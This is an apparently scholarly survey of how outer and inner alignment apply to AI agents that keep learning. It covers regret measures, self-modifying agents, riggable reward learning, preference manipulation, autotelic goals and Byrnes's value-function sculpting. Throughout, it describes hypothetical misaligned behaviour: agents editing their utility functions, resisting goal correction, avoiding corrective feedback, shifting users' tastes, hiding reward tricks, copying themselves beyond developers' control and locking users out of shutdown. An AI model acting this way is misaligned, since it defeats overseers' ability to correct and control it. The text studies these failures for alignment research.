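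To define when an agent has stopped learning, they first choose a basis, which is a set of other agents. For a neural network, the basis could contain one agent for each possible setting of the parameters. Learning then consists of switching from one member of the basis to another. The agent has stopped if, after some history h, it behaves like a single member λ_B forever:

λ(hh′) = λ_B(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

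A continual learning agent never reaches such a point. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents. The best agents are those that achieve

max_λ v(λ, e),

where e is the environment and v is a measure of performance, such as average reward.

In one example, an agent moves around a grid whose walls and rewards follow one of ten hidden layouts. The layout has a 0.1% chance of switching at each step, and the agent can't see which one is in force. Abel and colleagues tried two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. One version kept revising its estimates at a constant rate, while the other gradually reduced that rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average, as the researchers expected.

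The rewards in this example change about once every 1,000 steps, but v, the average reward over all the layouts the agent meets, never changes. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment can therefore be kept by replacing the best policy with the best learner and asking whether people would want that learner. This works if people want the rewards under every layout to count. It works less well for Cursor's coding agent, because a learner that began making unpenalized invalid calls sooner would have had a higher average reward.

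Whether an agent ever stops learning also depends on the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, a different basis can make a continual reinforcement learning problem no longer continual. They argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because designers can build only certain networks and use only certain learning rules. Still, the choice affects whether training counts as ending before use. A chatbot with frozen parameters and a growing memory has stopped learning if the basis is the set of possible parameter settings, but it may go on learning indefinitely if the basis is the set of policies without memory.

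### Static and dynamic regret

Another approach is to measure how much reward a learner has missed. Write r_t(π) for the reward that policy π would earn at step t under the rule in force at that step, and π_t for the policy the learner actually used. Over T steps, its static regret is

max_π Σ_t r_t(π) − Σ_t r_t(π_t),

and its dynamic regret is

Σ_t max_π r_t(π) − Σ_t r_t(π_t).

Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole period. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy at each step, so the benchmark changes whenever the reward does.

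In the invented example of Cursor's agent, an honest attempt scored −0.2, while an invalid call scored 0 for the first 100 tasks and −1 for the last 20. Suppose the agent makes invalid calls until 10 tasks after the change, then switches to honest attempts. It scores 0 on the first 100 tasks, −10 on the next 10 and −2 on the last 10, for a total of −12. The best fixed policy, making invalid calls throughout, totals −20, so the agent's static regret is −8, meaning it did better than any fixed policy. Making the best choice at each step totals −4, so the agent's dynamic regret is 8, because it reacted 10 tasks late.

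Dynamic regret settles which rule to use by scoring each task under the rule in force at the time. This makes it a natural measure for case (b), where people revise the reward, but it measures only how well the agent follows the revisions. Suppose Cursor had started with the strict rule and then, by mistake, dropped the penalty for the last 20 tasks. An agent that immediately began making invalid calls would have a dynamic regret of 0. An agent that kept making honest attempts would have a regret of 4, although its behaviour is what the company wants.

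No learner can keep dynamic regret low against every sequence of rewards. Suppose a coin toss at each step decides which of two actions earns 1 and which earns 0. Over 1,000 steps any learner earns about 500, but the best choice at each step earns 1,000, so the dynamic regret is about 500. Static regret is about 13 on average, because always taking the better action earns hardly more than guessing. A guarantee of low dynamic regret therefore has to assume a limit on how much the best policy changes. Developers who want such a guarantee have to revise their reward slowly enough, or announce the revisions in a form the system can use.

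Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should stop aiming for optimal policies in this setting altogether. Like Shah and colleagues in Tree Gridworld, they count all past experience as training and all future experience as testing. In place of optimality they propose to ask whether an agent would have gained by systematically changing its behaviour. For a change φ, such as "always use policy π instead", the regret is

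(1/T) Σ_t (E[return from step t with φ] − E[return from step t without φ]),

where the return is the discounted reward over the next H steps. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of such changes if its regret for each of them approaches zero.

If φ always substitutes the same policy, this is a form of static regret, but every comparison starts from a situation the agent actually reached. Bowling and Elelimy contrast it with policy regret, which depends on what would have happened if the other policy had been in control from the beginning, and nobody can observe that. Their measure avoids this problem, but they accept that it can't rank two agents, because the agents may have reached different situations. This is a serious limitation if an agent can influence its own rewards, because an agent that has made its users easy to please may have very low regret from then on.

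### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, classify changing environments by what changes and by what drives the change. The driver matters for alignment because a learner that can cause its rewards to change, rather than only adapting to new ones slowly or quickly, may also have preferences about which rewards it gets.

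The simplest case is an agent that can edit its own goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function scores each history from 0 to 1, and an ordinary reward is a special case. The designers care about the original function, u_1, and measure the agent's performance by it.

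The agent's behaviour depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future. If h_k is the history up to step k and γ is a discount that makes later steps count for less, a hedonistic agent at step t maximizes the expected value of

Σ_(k≥t) γ^(k−t) u_(k+1)(h_k),

in which each future step gets its score from the utility function the agent will have by then. A realistic agent maximizes

Σ_(k≥t) γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k),

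in which its present function scores everything. It also takes into account that changing its utility function would change what it does later. An ignorant agent uses the same sum but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, one command sets the agent's utility function to 1 in all circumstances. A hedonistic agent types the command because no other plan can score higher. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however badly the agent plays afterwards. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it expects that it would win fewer games if every position had utility 1.

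Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by u_1 in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only if they expect a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues' result holds even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

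The theorem shows how a goal could stay stable without anyone freezing the parameters. The agent keeps its goal because changing it would make that goal less likely to be achieved. But it has the same reason to keep a bad goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified u_1. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

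The model describes ideal agents that know exactly what each modification will do, which limits its use for predicting how current systems behave. It also treats a whole learning process as one policy, so the ordinary updates of Q-learning do not count as self-modification. It covers only changes to the utility function, and a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who has won.

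### Rigging a reward while learning it

While people are still teaching an agent its reward, the agent may be able to get an easier goal by influencing what they teach it, without having to edit itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function and maximizes it at the same time, which is case (c).

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the first answer as final. The banker reward is easier to earn, so the child can get 10 from it but only 1 from the doctor reward. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and chooses the reward by choosing which parent to ask.

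Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process turns a complete history h into probabilities for the possible reward functions R. It is uninfluenceable if those probabilities reflect only facts about the environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can then affect how much it learns about μ, but not what the right reward is. A process has the weaker property of being unriggable if, from any history so far, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the process is riggable.

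Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that the reward will favour white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

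They prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and hence the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of possible environments. But the equivalent process may be one that nobody intended. In a version of the career example where the parents' answers are independent, it includes an environment in which the correct reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

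Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the parents will give different answers, as before, and asking the mother lowers either reward by 1. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, instead of 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have scored higher under both rewards, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues call the child's choice sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the optimal policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward this way, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy do so.

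The experimenters tested these ideas with Q-learning agents on a four-by-three grid. Money lay just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father was one step to the west, and the mother was two steps to the east. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave each reward half weight. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward was whatever the mother would have answered if asked.

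| What the agent expects | Type of process | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The parents answer independently | Unriggable, but influenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Goes to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
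| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last case, the agent could predict that either parent would answer "doctor", and it estimated that it would get more reward if it never asked. An agent that learns from users could have a similar reason to avoid asking for feedback that it expects would lower its reward.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximize the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been turned on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

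The method has a drawback for systems that people correct as they go. It removes the agent's influence on the reward, including the useful influence that its mistakes have when people notice them. Cursor, for example, penalized invalid tool calls because its agent had been making them. If the agent's objective were the rule Cursor would have written without the agent, it might never have included that penalty. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They write that if people can modify a learning process at run time, "it will almost certainly be riggable", so designers must settle a great deal in advance to make one unriggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

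### When people's tastes change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a process for learning the right reward exists, and ask whether the agent can distort that process. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the person's own standards change and the AI system can influence them. One example is a news recommender that shifts its users' interests, as in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues.

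Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds a variable θ to an ordinary Markov decision process. θ represents the person's cognitive state, including any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the next situation. The same step can therefore get different scores depending on the person's cognitive state. The action affects both the situation and the person, through the probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), where θ′ is the person's next cognitive state.

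In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories scores −100 by his natural tastes, and doing nothing scores 10. If the system shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and his new tastes give showing them 100 and doing nothing −100. No policy is best by both sets of tastes. They call such a case normatively ambiguous.

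In a second case, a personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would side with Bob's natural tastes in the first case and the energetic Diana's preferences in the second. No formula that uses only the structure of the decision process can give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

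### One choice and two classifications

An invented example with two periods shows what this does to the split. A music service can play what a listener already likes, or spend the first month changing the listener's tastes. These are the scores:

| What the service does, and whose tastes judge it | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves tastes alone, judged by the original tastes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
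| Changes tastes, judged each month by the tastes held then | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Changes tastes, judged by the original tastes | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the system changes the listener's tastes competently, not by accident. If its base objective was to satisfy the original tastes, changing them scores 5 and leaving them alone would have scored 10, so the system is pursuing something other than its base objective, which is an inner failure. If its base objective was to satisfy the tastes the listener has at the time, changing them scores 14 instead of 10, so the choice is optimal for the base objective and gives no sign of an inner failure. It is an outer failure if the designers didn't want the system to change people's tastes. If they did, perhaps because they were building a music appreciation course, there is no failure.

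The system and the listener behave the same way in both cases. The only difference is which tastes the designers count as the base objective. The hedonistic chess agent is ambiguous in the same way. It has abandoned its goal if judged by u_1, but it has taken the best possible action if judged by the sum it was built to maximize.

Regret doesn't settle the question either. If 10 is the best possible score in the second month for a listener with the new tastes, then dynamic regret, calculated step by step, is 1 for changing the tastes, because the system earned 4 instead of 5 in the first month and the best possible score in the second. If the two complete plans are compared instead, each judged by the tastes held at the time, leaving the tastes alone has a regret of 4. If both plans are judged by the original tastes, changing them has a regret of 5.

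### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose tastes count. The last column shows how each applies to the music example, assuming that the listener's tastes would have stayed the same if the system had been absent or had done nothing.

| Objective | Which tastes judge each step | Main faults | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Often rewards changing people's tastes | Change them |
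| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection | Change them, if the new tastes give the first month a positive score |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock in old tastes, or make the person miserable later | Leave them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping tastes improve further, and can still reward influence | Leave them |
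| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | May permit little except doing nothing | Leave them |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Weakens the system, and can still reward influence | Leave them |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can reward moving people away from it | Depends on the set chosen |
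| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing | Leave them |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the match depends on simplifying assumptions. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a long period comes close to using real-time reward. Training a language model on people's judgments of its finished answers comes close to using final reward, because an answer can change the opinions of the person judging it. A company that learns a reward model once and then trains a system on it may be using initial reward.

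With real-time reward, showing Bob the theories becomes the better choice once the system plans three steps ahead, because it scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which one action permanently changes the person's reward function. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than without it, every optimal policy makes the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. A shorter horizon helps with this problem, but it also makes the system ignore later harm. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait for the immediate click, while one that looks further may not, because clickbait makes users trust the service less.

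Using the original tastes seems safer, since the system gains nothing by making people easier to please. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company learned his preferences, the system will keep him one. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same each time. Using the original tastes can also push people away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then scores each step at −10.

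ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. ParetoUD selects one of these policies for which any alternative among them that one version prefers is worse according to another version. In the music example, changing the listener's tastes fails the test because it scores 5 by the original tastes, while doing nothing scores 10. The same test would stop the system from nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

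Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designers already know every reward function a person could come to have. Real designers would have to learn these functions and could get them wrong. The assumption makes the negative result stronger, because even perfect knowledge of what each version of a person wants doesn't determine which version to serve.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, whatever objective U designers choose for scoring a complete history of situations, actions and cognitive states, there is a standard decision process with one fixed reward and the same optimal policies. They construct it by adding the history so far to the description of each situation and giving the full score U as a reward at the end. The 2019 definitions then apply. Outer alignment concerns whether U is the right way to combine a person's changing standards, and inner alignment concerns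 whether the system pursues U.

This construction needs a last step at which to give the system its score, and a continual learner may not have one. Some objectives, such as real-time reward, avoid this problem. Real-time reward requires only the person's current tastes, so the system can receive a score at every step. The objectives that are easiest to use for endless learning may therefore not be the ones people would choose for other reasons.

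### Goals the system sets for itself

In all these models, the designers or users supply the standard, even if the system can interfere with it. Case (d) drops this assumption. Researchers call a system that sets its own goals autotelic. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes such systems as reinforcement learners that work in environments without rewards and choose which goal to pursue. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that a system that only follows instructions isn't autotelic, because its goals come from someone else.

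*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a numerical description of the goal and R is its reward function. A survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes the usual learning loop. The agent observes its situation, picks a goal, tries to achieve it and stores what happened. It then takes a batch of stored experience, assigns new goals to some of it, calculates its own rewards and updates its policy. Finally, it updates its set of possible goals, its reward function and its method of picking goals.

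Suppose a robot tries to push a block onto a mat on its left, but the block ends up on a mat on its right. The robot can store the attempt as a success at the goal "right mat" and learn from it, so the reward depends on which goal the robot assigns to the attempt afterwards. If the robot has changed its reward function since the attempt, it also rescores the attempt with the new function. Rescoring Cursor's old tasks made sense because people had found a mistake in the old rule, but here nobody outside the system has judged the new function better.

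Designers can still ask part of the inner alignment question. While the robot is pursuing "right mat", they can check whether its policy tries to get the block there or has learned something that only looks similar, such as pushing everything to the right. This is the CoinRun problem for one goal at a time. The check depends on the test for "right mat" staying fixed. Suppose the robot at first counts a block as on the mat only if it lands within 5 centimetres of the centre, and later extends this to 50 centimetres. Its success rate might rise from 40% to 90% under the new reward function while staying at 40% under the earlier one, because its pushing has not improved.

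The way such an agent arrives at its goals will usually be what Armstrong and colleagues call riggable, because its goals depend on its experience, and its experience depends on what it does. But the agent may not try to rig them. In the loop the survey describes, the policy learns from rewards for one goal at a time, so this step doesn't reward it for ending up with easier goals later. That incentive could appear if designers also kept the agents that reported the most success, since an agent with a more lenient test of success would then have an advantage.

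Designers can fix the tests for success and let the agent choose among them. Each test then gives them a standard for inner alignment while the agent pursues that goal. Outer alignment depends on which goals the agent chooses, such as whether it practises skills that are useful to people. If the agent can also invent new tests, the designers can judge its goals only by a standard of their own that the agent doesn't control.

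## 2022 to 2025: a fixed reward with desires that keep changing

Steven Byrnes, one of the defenders of the terms "outer" and "inner", studies a learner that has one reward function for life but whose desires change as it learns from rewards. He kept the terms for this learner but redefined them. His learner differs from those in the formal models of changing rewards, where either the reward changes by itself or the agent can influence it.

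### A brain-like learner

Byrnes writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn in roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. Programmers would write its reward function, which would play the role of innate human drives, such as those that make pain unpleasant and make food pleasant to a hungry person. The system would also learn a world-model, which predicts what will happen, and a value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring. It would carry out plans that the value function rates highly.

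The world-model and the value function both keep learning for as long as the system runs, but they learn different things. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda improves a person's world-model without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

Byrnes assumes that the value function learns by temporal-difference learning or something similar. McGill University's *What is Reinforcement Learning for?* (2024) gives the standard rule. If V(s) is the value of situation s, and w stands for the parameters of V, then

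δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

w_(t+1) = w_t + αδ_t∇V(s_t).

The error δ_t is the difference between what the system expected and what it got, which is the reward r_t plus the discounted value of the next situation. The second line adjusts V(s_t) to reduce the error.

Suppose a fitness assistant gives a value of 2 to the situation where its user is putting on running shoes. The user sets off, the assistant gets a reward of 1, and it gives the new situation a value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5. If each situation has its own number in w and α = 0.1, the value of the first situation rises from 2 to 2.35. Neuroscientists have used errors of this kind since 1997 to model the activity of dopamine neurons, so the comparison with brains has some basis.

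### Two analogies with human beings

Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, defines outer alignment as agreement between the designer's intentions and the reward code, so that the code gives high rewards when the system does what the designer intended and low rewards when it doesn't. Inner alignment is agreement between the reward code and the value function, so that the value of a plan matches the reward that carrying it out would bring.

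The 2019 definitions concern a network that training happens to turn into a planner. Programmers wrote Byrnes's system as a planner, with a separate value function. Researchers can therefore ask about the system's desires without first establishing that a mesa-optimizer exists, although the value function may still be very hard to interpret.

Byrnes traces the two usages to two analogies with human beings.

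| | Evolution as the training process | The genome as the program, a lifetime as the training |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Reproductive fitness | The innate drives that the genome specifies |
| What training produces | The whole brain, including its drives and its ability to learn | What one person comes to want |
| The counterpart in AI | A search finds a network that has its own goals | Programmers write the reward and the learning algorithms, and the system learns its desires |

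How one classifies a failure depends on the analogy. If evolution is the training process, wanting birth control is an inner mismatch. In the lifetime analogy, if reproduction stands for the designer's intention, most of the mismatch is outer, because innate drives make sex rewarding whether or not it leads to a child.

A person who refuses an addictive drug shows an inner mismatch in Byrnes's sense. The drug would be highly rewarding, but the person's learned values count against taking it. Some people go further and change their future rewards to suit their present values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see it as tampering.

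Byrnes warned in 2022 that his usage of "inner alignment" hadn't caught on much, and that anyone else who used the term probably had the evolution analogy in mind. But his version suits a system that never stops learning, because the reward code stays the same and one can compare it with the value function at any time, before or after release.

Continued learning should also correct many inner failures. If the system overrates a plan and tries it, the low reward that follows reduces the plan's value. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that this correction comes too late for some plans, such as copying the system to computers outside its developers' control or editing the reward function. Hubinger made a similar point about updates after a catastrophe. Byrnes also makes an exception for a system that deliberately avoids the experiences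 that would correct it.

### Over-sculpting

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes updates to the value function as sculpting the system's desires. The more the system learns, the better its desires match the reward function, including any mistakes in the code. This is over-sculpting, and it leads to specification gaming. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, a capable enough system may discover that it can force people to approve.

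Suppose the fitness assistant's reward depends on the steps counted by a wearable tracker. At first the assistant dislikes the idea of leaving the tracker on a running washing machine and gives it a value of −4. Each time the user leaves it there by accident, the tracker counts thousands of steps and the assistant gets a reward of 10. If nothing else of value follows, each accident moves the value a tenth of the way towards 10, so four accidents take it from −4 to −2.6, −1.34, −0.21 and then 0.81. The assistant now likes the idea and may begin to suggest it.

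By Byrnes's definition, each of these updates improved inner alignment, because it made the value function a better guide to the reward. He had noticed this problem in 2022, when he considered a system that could hack into its own reward function and set the reward to any level. A value function that predicted rewards perfectly would rate this plan extremely highly, but a system whose value function didn't predict them perfectly would be inner misaligned by definition.

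Byrnes's answer was to judge updates without dividing alignment into inner and outer. He called an update good if it brought the system's values closer to the designer's intention and bad if it moved them further away, which is close to the standard Turner proposed later that year. This is a large concession for someone who uses the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", because designers who follow his advice will sometimes want to prevent an update that would improve inner alignment.

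### Under-sculpting

If too much updating is harmful, designers could stop it at some point. Byrnes rules out freezing the world-model, since the system must keep learning about the world to do anything important. Freezing the value function seems more feasible to him. The system might then lack some useful habits, but he thinks it could still make and carry out plans.

Byrnes thinks stopping all such updates at a set time is too crude. Early stopping is a standard technique in machine learning, and it works when a model learns the true pattern before the noise. Here it would work only if the system learned the intended desire before the unwanted one, and Byrnes doubts that this will generally happen. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what other people believe, but the unwanted version is directly connected to something the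 system can observe, which is people getting annoyed. Byrnes expects the system to learn that version first, so early stopping would preserve the wrong desire.

A system whose updates stop also has desires that depend on what happened to it beforehand. If two copies of the fitness assistant were frozen on the same day, and one user had left the tracker on the washing machine four times while the other never had, the copies would want different things despite having the same code. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it a minor danger that mainly makes the system harder to predict. With a system that maximizes reward, people can at least read the reward function and think about which strategies would score well.

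Byrnes is more worried about concepts. In 2023 he had suggested finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the system, manually making the system strongly desire it, and preventing other desires from ever competing with it. He has since become more pessimistic, because a concept like this is a loose bundle of associations that change as the system learns about the world. Some new technology might fit half of the associations very well and the other half badly, and he sees no reason to expect the system to resolve the conflict as people would.

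He thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly another word for "good". When people judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they draw on all their moral reactions, but the system would have the concept without those reactions.

A system's goal can change even when its value function is frozen, because the goal's meaning depends on a world-model that keeps changing. In a 2022 essay, Byrnes imagines a system that has been reliably helpful for seven years, then reads some philosophy, comes to believe that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above rocks.

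Researchers disagree about how bad such failures would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the pessimists but admits that he has no crisp argument. One commenter objected that today's language models are already good at applying human moral judgment to unfamiliar cases. Byrnes, who had partly anticipated this objection, thinks many of these cases aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He also attributes the models' good behaviour mainly to imitating human writing, and expects imitation to matter less in future systems. His argument depends on that change in how AI is built, so it gives little reason to expect the same failure in current models.

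### Systems that protect their own desires

A system may also limit its own updates. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. An AI system could similarly avoid situations that would change its desires in ways it doesn't want. It could also use more direct methods, such as setting its own learning rate to zero, building a successor that learns differently, or inspecting each update before accepting it.

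This can be good or bad for the designers. The fitness assistant might see that more accidents with the washing machine would change what it wants, so it might remind its user to wear the tracker. But an assistant that already liked the washing machine could protect that desire too, by hiding the trick from anyone who might penalize it.

Byrnes expects capable systems to protect their desires by default. He compares them to a man years into a campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. Everitt and colleagues proved a similar result for idealized agents that judge the future by their present goals. Byrnes doesn't think such self-protection is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires and think they have grown wiser. A commenter replied that ordinary people don't pursue their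 goals hard enough to think of protecting them, so they are weak evidence about much more intelligent systems.

The value function starts out random, so the designers need it to keep changing early on. Byrnes's 2022 essay describes two reasons for safety, with the second replacing the first as the system learns. At first, the system is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. Later, the designers hope, it will understand and approve of the process that updates its goals. If it becomes competent enough to interfere before it approves of that process, neither reason applies.

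### How the pair relates to outer and inner misalignment

Byrnes had used "inner misalignment" and "goal misgeneralization" as near-synonyms, and likewise "outer misalignment" and "specification gaming". *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes goal misgeneralization as desires going wrong because they weren't updated, and specification gaming as updates making desires worse. He presents these descriptions as a complement to his earlier definitions, and says they extend more naturally to systems with a different design.

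This description suits endless learning because engineers have to decide whether to allow a particular update, and it doesn't require them to choose a moment when training ended. But they still have to know what they want. The person who refuses an addictive drug has blocked an update, and most people would call that a success.

A commenter who preferred the new terms to "outer" and "inner" pointed out that they suggest a happy medium between two problems, although a system can have both at once. The fitness assistant might have learned from experience to like the washing machine. It might also like the untried idea of locking its user out of the settings that switch it off. More updating would strengthen the first desire, and could correct the second only after the assistant had locked the user out.

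### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a system does and on the state of the world outside it. He thinks the division into outer and inner alignment is natural for such rewards. Suppose a designer wants a system that tries to do X but gets one that tries to do something else. This could be an outer failure, in which the system did something other than X and the code rewarded it, or an inner failure, in which the system did X for the wrong reasons and the code rewarded that. A different behaviorist reward wouldn't help with the inner failure, because the behaviour was already right.

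This changes if the reward can also depend on what the system is thinking. The designer could then withhold the reward when the system does X only to look good. If the reward code doesn't do that, doing X for the wrong reasons is an outer failure as well as an inner one. Shah found the same ambiguity in his pull-request scenarios.

Byrnes thinks human compassion works through rewards of this second kind. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a button each day and promises that nobody will know if he presses it. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a cup of bubble tea, and he refuses.

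Byrnes compares this with an AI system in a laboratory that breaks small rules without getting caught and earns rewards. The system comes to want to break rules whenever it can get away with it. Its reward function doesn't respond to the rule-breaking unless someone catches it. Byrnes, however, finds the thought of the suffering aliens unpleasant in itself, and this works as a penalty.

His explanation is that the brain contains a learned detector for thoughts about other people. The detector learns only while other people are physically present. At other times it still works, but its learning rate is zero, so people don't unlearn compassion by thinking about those who are far away.

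The same arrangement can preserve mistakes. If just thinking about a spider triggers fear, that fear may persist through thousands of encounters with harmless spiders, because nothing in the brain checks whether the reaction was justified.

If Byrnes is right about this, "fixed reward" becomes ambiguous. The innate code stays the same throughout life, but the detector it relies on learns from experience, so the same thought may be painful at fifty and not at five. If the detector fails to respond to some group of people, one could call this a fault in the reward, since the reward depends on the detector, or a fault in what the person learned.

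Commenters questioned how much of human morality comes from innate rewards. One said that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them, and argued that moral progress came largely from culture and explicit reasoning. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. Another suspected that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thought fear of punishment explains more good behaviour than compassion does. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that such a reward is possible, not that it always works.

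### What if the reward code changes?

Byrnes's distinction between inner and outer alignment still applies to an agent that never stops learning, because the reward function stays fixed. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a design in which the reward function changes too. They expect future agents to learn throughout their lives, mostly from their own experience. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results or a user's resting heart rate, rather than from experts who judge an action before seeing its consequences.

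In their sketch, a neural network combines these signals into a reward that depends on the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton suggest that adjusting the reward this way could "identify and correct any misalignment". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they think continuous interaction may itself make such agents safer.

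Suppose that feedback of this kind changes the fitness assistant's reward, so that putting a tracker on a washing machine now earns −5 instead of 10. The assistant's value for the trick has already settled at 10, so on this point it was perfectly inner aligned before the change and is badly misaligned after it, even though the assistant itself is the same. If each incident moves the value a tenth of the remaining distance to −5, the value falls below zero after 11 more incidents. Byrnes's definition still works, but whether the assistant counts as inner aligned now depends on the date. The number of incidents needed to change the value's sign is a small example of what Ngo called goal robustness.

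As with rewards learned from human comparisons, it is unclear what counts as the reward code. Silver and Sutton note that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the changing mixture of signals as something the agent builds to maximize that reward. On this view, if the mixture puts too much weight on steps and the assistant exhausts its user, this is a failure of learning inside the system. If the current mixture counts as the reward code instead, the same mistake is an outer failure.

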